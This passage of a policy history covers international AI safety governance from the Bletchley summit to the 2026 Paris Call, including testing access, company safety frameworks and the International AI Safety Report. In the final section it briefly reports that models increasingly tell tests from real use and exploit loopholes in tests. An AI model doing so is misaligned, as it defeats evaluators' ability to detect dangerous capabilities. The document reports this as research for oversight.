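It is unclear what the companies promised. In the chair's statement, no company commits to handing over a model. In the longer summary of the summit, the UK government wrote that companies had agreed to "support the next iteration of their models to undergo appropriate independent evaluation and testing". Clifford went further, telling the committee that the companies would work with governments, including their national security bodies, to test the next generation of models before release. Asked whether the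 companies could back out, Clifford said that the agreement was not binding and that in theory they could "walk away from it tomorrow".

British officials wanted to use each model in the form the public would get. They did not ask for the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone would need to run a copy. They could test a chatbot as a chatbot, but they needed to test an openly released model in full because its users could change it. The agreements then under negotiation also kept the testers' questions out of any later version of the model, which might otherwise learn from them what the testers knew about, say, building a weapon.

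### Who got access to the models

In the summer of 2023, before the summit, three leading developers agreed to open their models to the British team that became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). In 2024 the institute reported that it had tested one frontier model before release and that leading companies were engaging seriously with its work. But the news site Politico found, according to the Center for AI Safety, that only Google DeepMind had given the institute early access, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that MPs on the science committee also found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. They called on the next government to name any company that refused and publish its reasons.

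No such list seems to have followed. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. The minister declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security reasons (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Such secrecy may be necessary, since companies don't want rivals to know about unreleased models, but it means that hardly anyone outside the institute and the companies can tell whether a company has broken its promise.

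The institute has since had at least one clear success. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it did not release to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

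The American government got the broadest access. Its own institute made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the institute, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see capabilities that the safeguards would normally block. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

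This is close in substance to what Sunak's group discussed in 2023, when all five companies were present. But NIST presented the agreements as following from the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, and did not mention Bletchley. A new president from the other party had taken office since the summit. His administration is unlikely to have continued the testing out of loyalty to a British summit, and its own interest in how the models could affect national security is enough to explain the decision.

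That interest can also work against Britain. Politico reported in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior official explained that "they're American companies". The testing statement does not rule this out, because the governments had accepted responsibility for testing models developed in their own countries, and most of the companies at Bletchley were American. Britain had hoped to test models for the world, but its access depended on the companies' goodwill and, ultimately, their government's.

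### What other bodies were doing

Many other bodies were working on AI in 2023. The OECD had adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019, and the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, later based its own principles on it. The G7, under Japan's presidency, had just used its Hiroshima process to produce guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The United Nations (UN) had a new advisory body on AI, and its cultural agency, UNESCO, had issued a recommendation on AI ethics that covered more countries than any other text. The Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. On the eve of the summit, President Biden issued an executive order on AI, which Clifford described as extremely broad and close to Britain's view of misuse and loss of control.

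None of these brought the American and Chinese governments together with the leading companies to discuss the most capable models. The G7 did not include China, and Clifford said Britain had not wanted to rely on the UN because its processes were usually slow. The summit filled this gap only partly, because the organisers went back to the G7 and a few friendly countries for testing. The chair's summary welcomes the G7 code as a baseline for developers and lists many standards bodies whose work the summit did not try to replace.

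### Two new institutes

The founding of the British and American AI safety institutes is arguably the summit's most lasting effect. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists the two institutes among the summit's major tangible outcomes.

Most of the British institute existed before the summit. Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, told the committee that Ian Hogarth had begun building a government taskforce on AI models about six months earlier. The taskforce had hired researchers from universities and companies, published two progress reports, and recruited an advisory board that included Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. At the summit, the government made the taskforce permanent and renamed it. Mian called the event an important test and milestone for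 the team, whose researchers presented early findings at each roundtable. The government also promised to maintain the institute's funding until the end of the decade. It might have done so without a summit, but an audience of 28 countries gave it a good reason to make the promise then.

The American case is harder to judge. Vice-President Kamala Harris spoke about the new institute in London on 1 November, the first day of the summit. Mian said that the United States had confirmed its plan shortly beforehand, after weeks of close contact with British officials. Martin, writing for the Blavatnik School of Government, argued that newspapers were wrong to say the Americans had "upstaged" Britain, and that the summit was a "forcing function" that pushed the United States to produce a policy by a certain date. The timing is consistent with his argument. But the US government was already working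 with AI companies, seven of which had made voluntary commitments to the White House before the summit, and it had prepared a very large executive order that went far beyond anything the British had planned.

So the evidence is strongest that the summit affected the date. The two countries also chose the same name and a similar task, which suggests that they influenced each other, though perhaps more during the preparations than at the summit itself. Officials in both countries would probably have built some capacity to test models anyway, much as NIH had set up its advisory committee before Asilomar.

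The British body has since been renamed the AI Security Institute. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, by November 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is formally an independent part of the Commerce Department. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it. The American government can now test more models than expected in 2023, but other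 countries learn less from the results than the Bletchley participants had planned.

### The summit against GovAI's six aims

Garfinkel and Heim sorted the suggestions from the GovAI workshop into six aims. These aims are useful for judging the summit because outsiders proposed them before anyone knew its results.

| Aim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shared statements and commitments by states | 28 countries and the EU recognised a potential for catastrophic harm | Met |
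| Seeds of new international institutions | An international scientific assessment, but only national testing bodies | Partly met |
| Showing and spreading British policy | Britain presented its tests and a guide to good company practice; how far others copied it is unclear | Partly met |
| Commitments from AI companies | Support for outside testing, in loose terms | Partly met |
| Wider understanding of risks and policies | Delegates saw demonstrations but still disagreed about priorities | Partly met |
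| Further summits | South Korea and France agreed to host | Met |

The summit missed none of the six aims, but they are broad and some are easy to meet. The workshop's more specific ideas were less successful. Participants had suggested that companies might promise to spend a minimum share of their resources on safety, or to pause development if a test gave a worrying result, but the testing statement contains neither promise. They had also thought that Britain could present plans for licensing AI developers, but it had no such plans.

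Delegates at Bletchley also discussed bolder measures. The UK government listed eight topics for later summits, including a rule that developers must prove a model safe before release, with the model presumed dangerous until they do. Two others were government testing of models early in training, not only once they are finished, and limits on how often a system may fail or surprise its users. Several participants expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Participants agreed that common safety standards were necessary and should be scientifically measurable, but nobody at the summit proposed a measurement.

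### Who was left out

Critics complained that governments and rich companies dominated the summit, while groups working on AI's present harms had little part in it. Martin, who broadly supported the event, called the concern legitimate and warned that countries such as Nigeria, Brazil and India would not accept an Anglo-American conversation for long. Much of the discussion was also closed. When MPs asked which points had been hardest to agree on, Clifford would not describe the negotiations or what individuals had said in private sessions.

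Mian replied to the committee that the press had "massively oversold" the split between people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe. The government had published a list of the civil society organisations that attended, and Mian thought they did not all belong to one camp. Before the summit, officials held discussions with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK. Ministers said in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that they had gathered views from hundreds of people and organisations in Britain. The organisers also published points from the closed roundtables, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) includes those from the first day.

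Clifford added that social harms had been on the agenda. In one demonstration, researchers changed the hints about social class in a question to an AI model, and the model gave less ambitious advice to a person who seemed working class.

This is a good answer to the charge that the summit ignored present harms, but a weaker one to the complaint about who took part. A list of the organisations that came doesn't show which others asked to come and couldn't, and consulting people beforehand doesn't give them a part in settling the wording. The testing statement lists only governments and companies as participants, although the chair's summary mentions people from civil society at the leaders' meetings that day. A small meeting does make it easier to agree on a text, and the critics' point would matter less if the organisers had asked for wider comment on a draft. Clifford had about ten weeks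 in the job, which would have left little time for that.

### Britain after Bletchley

Britain still has no general law on AI. In 2023 Mian told MPs that a bill was unnecessary because no regulator had yet shown that it lacked the powers to deal with AI in its field. Some MPs were unconvinced, and the science committee had already recommended a narrow bill. In September 2026 Parliament's human rights committee called for a comprehensive law. The government responded on 20 November by again pointing to existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

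Ten days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a different reason for waiting, saying that countries should first agree on common principles. He told a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four "guardrails". First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors.

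Much of this repeats what governments endorsed at Bletchley. The main new element is the fear that AI systems may soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement, which Burnham called a "dangerous tipping point". The forum is also new. The G20 includes Russia, Argentina, Mexico and South Africa, none of which is listed as attending Bletchley, and China would be a full member of the talks from the start. Companies are not members of the G20, so Burnham has spoken separately to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and plans to call Sam Altman of OpenAI.

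The wider membership will make agreement harder. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a report by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. Britain also comes to the talks without a law of its own. It can offer other countries its institute's expertise, but the events of September 2026 suggest the institute may not always have the newest models to test. A law that made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain would give it a firmer claim, though companies might release their models there later or not at all.

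The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those details will show whether the Compact can go further than the Declaration. In a letter that Burnham asked it to publish, the institute said that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Governments could therefore agree to the first guardrail by the target date, the G20 summit of November 2027, without knowing how to meet it. Burnham has conceded that countries may have to start on safeguards before then.

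## The Seoul summit and the companies' safety commitments, 2024

At Bletchley the companies had agreed to support outside testing, but the terms were so loose that it was hard to say what would break the agreement. South Korea and Britain held the next summit in Seoul six months later and obtained a promise that was easier to check. On 21 May 2024 they announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

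Every company from Sunak's smaller meeting at Bletchley signed. So did IBM, Cohere of Canada, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. Britain had left China out of the talks on testing, so Zhipu's signature made participation slightly broader. The UK government last added names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025. The four later signatories, Magic and Nvidia of the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax of China, brought the total to twenty.

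### What the companies promised

AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text of the companies' commitments in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text groups eight commitments under three outcomes.

| Outcome | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Companies manage the risks | I. Assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
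| | II. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and check how close each model is |
| | III. Explain which safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds |
| | IV. Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold |
| | V. Keep improving their ability to do all this |
| Companies are accountable | VI. Follow commitments I–V, with assigned roles and enough resources |
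| Companies are open about their approach | VII. Publish how they are carrying out I–VI, apart from sensitive details |
| | VIII. Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" |

The signatories' strongest promise, in Commitment IV, is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risks below the thresholds. In the release game, this is a promise to wait regardless of what rivals do.

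Each company chooses its own thresholds. It should take advice from trusted parties, including its home government "as appropriate", explain how it arrived at the thresholds, and give examples of situations in which the risk would be intolerable. It should also be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. So the companies agreed on an action and on the kind of measurement it needed, but not on the measurement itself. (Governments at the summit set themselves the aim of developing shared thresholds, as Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports.)

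The commitments let companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the changes and their reasons. They also cover only models that match or exceed "the most advanced models". This definition omits the word "today's", which had made the Bletchley version ambiguous, so the threshold seems to rise as models improve. A company that has fallen behind could therefore argue that it has no frontier model to assess.

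### Who published a framework

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed frameworks of this kind in 2023 and has kept count of them since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) names three signatories that had released detailed policies before the summit: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, the month after the deadline, METR (2025) counted twelve, with new policies from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The December edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), also lists twelve.

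| Evidence up to | Signatories counted | With a published framework |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, before the summit | 16 | 3 |
| March 2025 | 20 | 12 |
| December 2025 | 20 | 12 |
| June 2026 | 7 | 5 |

Eight of the twenty signatories therefore missed the deadline and still had no framework ten months later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six that had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had released a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

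The figures for June 2026 come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade nine leading AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Of the seven that had signed at Seoul, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework. The number in the last row is lower because the index doesn't cover the other thirteen signatories, not because of a decline. It therefore doesn't show whether any of those thirteen have published a framework since.

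A company can publish a framework without following it. Two years after the pledge, the institute recorded Anthropic and Meta as having substantially carried out their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still doing so. For Anthropic, at least, the evidence was the company's own answer to a survey.

### What the frameworks contain

Some of the published frameworks omit things that the companies promised at Seoul. In December 2025 METR found that nine of the twelve had the capability thresholds that commitment II calls for. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development, but the two groups only partly overlapped. Amazon and xAI, for example, had conditions only for halting deployment, and Magic and Nvidia only for halting development. Six of the twenty signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had thresholds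 and both kinds of halting condition, so their written frameworks covered the core of commitments II and IV.

METR recorded whether each element was present. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, compared the same twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria in four groups: how the company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, what it does about them, and who is responsible. With each score they gave quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

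In outline, their ideal framework starts with a company stating the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Suppose it will accept no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year that its model helps someone cause an epidemic. It can't observe this chance directly, so it chooses a test of how much the model helps novices with dangerous biology, and a score above which the model needs stronger protection. It also chooses a measure of that protection, such as the share of dangerous requests its filters block, and the level the filters must reach. If a model passes the chosen score and the filters can't reach the required level, the company pauses.

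None of the frameworks came close to this. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words like "severe" with no explanation of how to measure them. Most frameworks had almost nothing on identifying unforeseen kinds of risk. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Many also avoided firm commitments on the most important decisions, writing that they "may consider" a pause and leaving it unclear who could order one.

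Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The gap was widest for governance, where the best practices would earn 75 per cent and the median company scored 20. This is the most useful result in the study because it counters the excuse that the science is too immature. A company does not need new science to appoint a risk officer or an auditor. The excuse is more plausible for risk analysis, where the best practices would earn only 39 per cent.

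These scores do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, because a company could keep every promise it made there and still score badly against the standards of a nuclear power station. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a framework may not reflect what a company does, that they assessed whether commitments were present and not how good they were, and that the scoring involved judgement. The standard was also partly their own, since they based the criteria on work led by their co-author Siméon Campos. The Future of Life Institute's index is not an independent check on their findings about frameworks. Its own panel gave the grades, but it used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for that part.

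### The White House commitments

The US government had obtained a similar set of promises before Seoul. Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies on these commitments. The Seoul text lists the same eight commitments, in the same order, as "current best practices" that its signatories also affirm. The study is therefore also indirect evidence on that part of the Seoul pledge, which ten of the sixteen companies made.

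Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken from the wording of the pledge, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company got a point only if it had published enough evidence itself by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 per cent, with eleven scoring zero.

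The average of 53 per cent does not show that these companies behaved better than those with a median of 18 per cent in SaferAI's study, because Wang and colleagues compared companies with their own promises, while Stelling and colleagues compared them with an outside ideal. A company may also have scored zero only because it said nothing. Apart from the commitment to public reporting, the companies had not promised the White House that they would publish evidence, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Some promises were also a poor fit for some signatories, since a company that builds few models has few weights to protect.

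Wang and colleagues thought the main design flaw was that nobody had arranged to monitor the promises. They recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show success and require, for example, a public report after six months. The Seoul commitments partly meet this recommendation because they include a named document and a date. They also made some difference to what the public can see. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that Cohere, Meta or Nvidia protected their model weights. By December 2025, according to METR, all three had published frameworks with security measures for weights. The companies may have had the same measures all along, but outsiders could now hold them to the published versions.

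### How much the pledge caused

Three of the twelve frameworks were published before the summit, so the pledge cannot have produced them. Of the nine published afterwards, two came from Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the first signatories and may have signed because they already planned to publish. The fairest test is of the thirteen first signatories that had no detailed policy in May 2024. Seven of them had published a framework by March 2025, and the other six had not by the end of 2025.

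The timing suggests that the deadline mattered. Nine frameworks appeared in the ten months after the summit, and none in the nine months after that. If companies had only been following a trend, a few more would probably have appeared later in 2025. Companies were also not yet legally required to publish, since the European and Californian rules on frameworks date from July and September 2025. But they could see that rules were coming, and some of the seven might have published within a year or two anyway.

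Comparing signatories with companies that never signed is of limited help in judging the summit's effect. Two companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not sign and have no published framework. But both are Chinese, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that did sign, has no published framework either. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of AI safety commitments in December 2024, under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess safety before release and to keep testing afterwards. METR's index links to an analysis of how closely these commitments mirror the Seoul ones, so the summit may have had some influence on companies that stayed away from it.

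METR had introduced the idea in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and Anthropic had put it into practice that September. The summit probably spread a practice of three leading developers to several others and got them to adopt it by a set date. It is much harder to show that any company handled a model differently as a result.

### Weaker and stronger versions

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic had committed to a unilateral pause, but in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, it committed only to consider one, depending on what competitors were doing. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One expert on the institute's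 panel thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". All four companies were among the six whose frameworks had contained thresholds and both kinds of halting condition. The institute's index does not cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

There is a reasonable case for the change, because a developer that waits alone gets the worst result in the release game, and the public may gain little if a less careful rival releases a similar model. A promise to wait only if others do is therefore easier to believe. But if both developers make that promise, they can keep it by both waiting or by both releasing, so it does not settle which will happen. Something similar happened in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support. The institute points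 out that all three made this conditional on several companies in several countries stopping together on terms that others could verify, and that no company offered to go first.

Commitment IV has no exception for competition. A company could still cite the clause that lets signatories change their approach, but that clause requires them to give their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that, without a record of changes, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Revisions are also frequent. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from February 2026 or later.

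The same companies have strengthened other parts of their frameworks. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misaligned models, and models used only internally. Meta's describes threats in more detail and has provisions on loss of control. Anthropic has committed to outside reviews of its risk reports. The institute connects the fuller frameworks with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, so legislation may have prompted these improvements more than the summit did.

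### What happens to a company that falls short

The Seoul text contains no procedure for dealing with a signatory that misses the deadline or publishes a poor framework. When the commitments came out, Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory rules, and whether voluntary promises were enough when companies had been slow to give the department's institute early access to models (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and called the commitments "a historic first", but did not mention any consequence for companies that broke them. The government's page for the commitments records only two changes, its first publication and the addition of more signatories.

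In practice, a company that breaks its commitments faces no penalty except embarrassment by outside groups such as METR, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute. The embarrassment seems to work best on companies that care about their reputation for safety. Mistral came last of the nine companies in the institute's index, more than a year after missing the deadline.

### From promise to law

By July 2026, two jurisdictions had turned the central promise made at Seoul into a legal duty or something close to one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) was therefore a little too pessimistic when it concluded that month that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place.

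In the European Union, the AI Act puts binding obligations on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as posing systemic risk. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that does not sign must show this another way. As Zhang and colleagues explain, signatories must have a safety and security framework before they put a model on the market. The framework must define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, with at least one tier beyond what the model can already do, so that the company plans for a danger before the model reaches it. The company must also estimate when it might build a model that goes beyond the highest tier. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks;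 harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

This is much more specific than commitment II. The Code also gives companies two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the whole Code, according to the Future of Life Institute, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign. Signatories supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so Mistral may have one that the public has not seen.

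In the United States, the states have acted first. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it will do if so. Developers have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish and implement frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. The Future of Life Institute lists an Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, with these two. An executive order of December 2025 challenged state laws on AI, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding them would generally take an act of Congress.

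California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. That is less than 0.2% of the $600 million or more that Clifford had expected the models of 2024 to cost. Unlike the loss of an NIH grant, a fine of this size would not by itself change the best choice in the release game, although the lawsuit and the publicity might cost a company more.

Another weakness of the Californian approach is that developers can lower their risk of a violation by committing to less, because the state holds them to what they have written. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a promise to "consider" a pause is very hard to break. The European Code partly avoids this problem by prescribing what a framework must contain. At Seoul, a company could sign the commitments and then publish nothing. California's law closes that gap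 for large frontier developers. The Code closes it only partly: signatories must have a framework and give it to the AI Office, but the public may never see it.

It's not clear how much the summit influenced the laws. Legislators could have copied the idea of safety frameworks from Anthropic or METR. But by the time they acted, a dozen companies had published frameworks, partly because of the summit, so the industry could not easily argue that writing one was impossible.

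### The Paris Call, November 2026

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, some in Paris and others by video, to agree on a new text. The meeting was separate from the 2025 summit and took place on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signing that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies and four civil society organisations also signed, including SaferAI and Bengio's research group LawZero. The list was still open, and a day later the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but left out one of the companies, Sakana AI of Japan.

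Only five of the ten companies that signed the Paris Call had also signed at Seoul: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign the new text, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits the Seoul commitments with helping to lay the groundwork.

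| Subject | Seoul, 2024 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promises | Companies | Governments, companies and researchers |
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets its own and checks its models against them | None; the parties will establish a common framework for evaluation and risk management |
| Stopping | No development or deployment if risks cannot be kept below thresholds | Mechanisms to shut models down, including in training and internal use; no rule on when to use them |
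| Outside testing | Companies consider outside results "as appropriate" | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Publication | A safety framework and how the company is carrying it out | Capabilities, limits and known risks; non-sensitive test results in a standard format |
| Incidents | Work towards sharing information | Commitment to reporting and early warning, with details still to be explored |
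| Internal governance | Assigned roles and enough resources | Also independent oversight and reporting lines that protect researchers |
| Whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Governments will offer confidential channels |
| Legal responsibility | Not mentioned | Governments recognise a need to clarify it for large-scale damage |
| Deadline | The next summit | None |

The Paris Call addresses more issues than the Seoul commitments. Its signatories acknowledge that people can remove the safeguards from openly released models, a subject the governments at Bletchley had avoided. They also want a public repository of testing methods and a common format for test results, so that others can compare them. The governments take on tasks of their own, whereas in the Seoul commitments they appeared mainly as advisers to the companies.

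The Paris text is weaker on the central question of when to stop. The companies promised only to have the means of stopping, whereas at Seoul they had said under what condition they would not go ahead. A shutdown mechanism is necessary for keeping the Seoul promise, and it is good that the Paris commitment extends to training and internal use. But a company that has such a mechanism can still decide never to use it. The change is consistent with the retreat from unilateral pauses, and the weaker commitment may be as much as these companies were prepared to sign in 2026.

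The text also qualifies developers' support for outside testing twice, with "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test its models would not have to change anything, and one that doesn't could argue that testing was not appropriate. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc. It also sets no date and requires no document. The Seoul promise had both, which let METR count who had kept it.

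The signatories commit themselves to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", with independent evaluation. This clause could turn out to be stronger than anything agreed at Seoul, but how much it demands depends on what each country's authorities have established. France, Finland and the Netherlands apply the EU's AI Act, so companies there already have obligations to comply with. Britain has no such law, so the clause adds little there until the government sets or recognises a standard.

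## The International AI Safety Report

To keep the promises made at Seoul or in the Paris Call, companies and governments need to know what a model can do, how it could cause harm and how well the safeguards work. The companies know most about this, but they also have products to sell. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) later told Parliament that governments at Bletchley had backed an independent international assessment of what frontier AI can do and what harm it may cause. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and has won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science.

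The International AI Safety Report summarises research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on ways to reduce those risks. It contains no new experiments. The single report agreed at Bletchley has become a series.

| Edition | Date | Experts | Advisers nominated by | Next summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, EU, UN | Seoul |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | Paris |
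| Second report | February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 countries, EU, OECD, UN | New Delhi |

The summits set the deadlines, and the first one was very tight. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), was written in six months and, by its own account, left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly". The writers had more time for the first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), but still struggled to keep up. They finished it on 5 December 2024. Before it came out the next month, OpenAI released test results showing that its new model, o3, beat many human experts on some tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front warning readers that AI had gained capabilities since the experts assessed its risks.

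The team therefore published two short updates in late 2025. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with the chair, reports the team's explanation that the field was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report". The first update came out in October. The second, which the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) dates to 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. Some delay was still unavoidable, and the second full report, published on 3 February 2026, relied on evidence from before December 2025.

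Some of the second report's findings are directly relevant to what the companies promised at Seoul. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also found that models had become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests. A developer could therefore test for a dangerous capability in good faith and still miss it before release.

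### Who writes the report and who can change it

The British government published the rules for the first report in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (February 2024). The chair decides the scope, chooses the writers and has the final say on the wording, while a secretariat handles the administration. The EU, the UN and every country invited to Bletchley can each nominate one adviser, and the OECD joined them for the first full report. The nominees include Canada's chief science adviser, a Kenyan ministry official and Japan's Hiroaki Kitano, who had presented the Nobel Turing Challenge at the National Academies workshop.

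The advisers help shape the scope and then comment on drafts, in at least two meetings that the chair runs. The secretariat collects their comments and coordinates the edits. The chair tries to get the advisers to agree and decides if they can't, so a government's nominee can't force the removal of a sentence. Near the end, the advisers see an almost final version, and any who still disagree can have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

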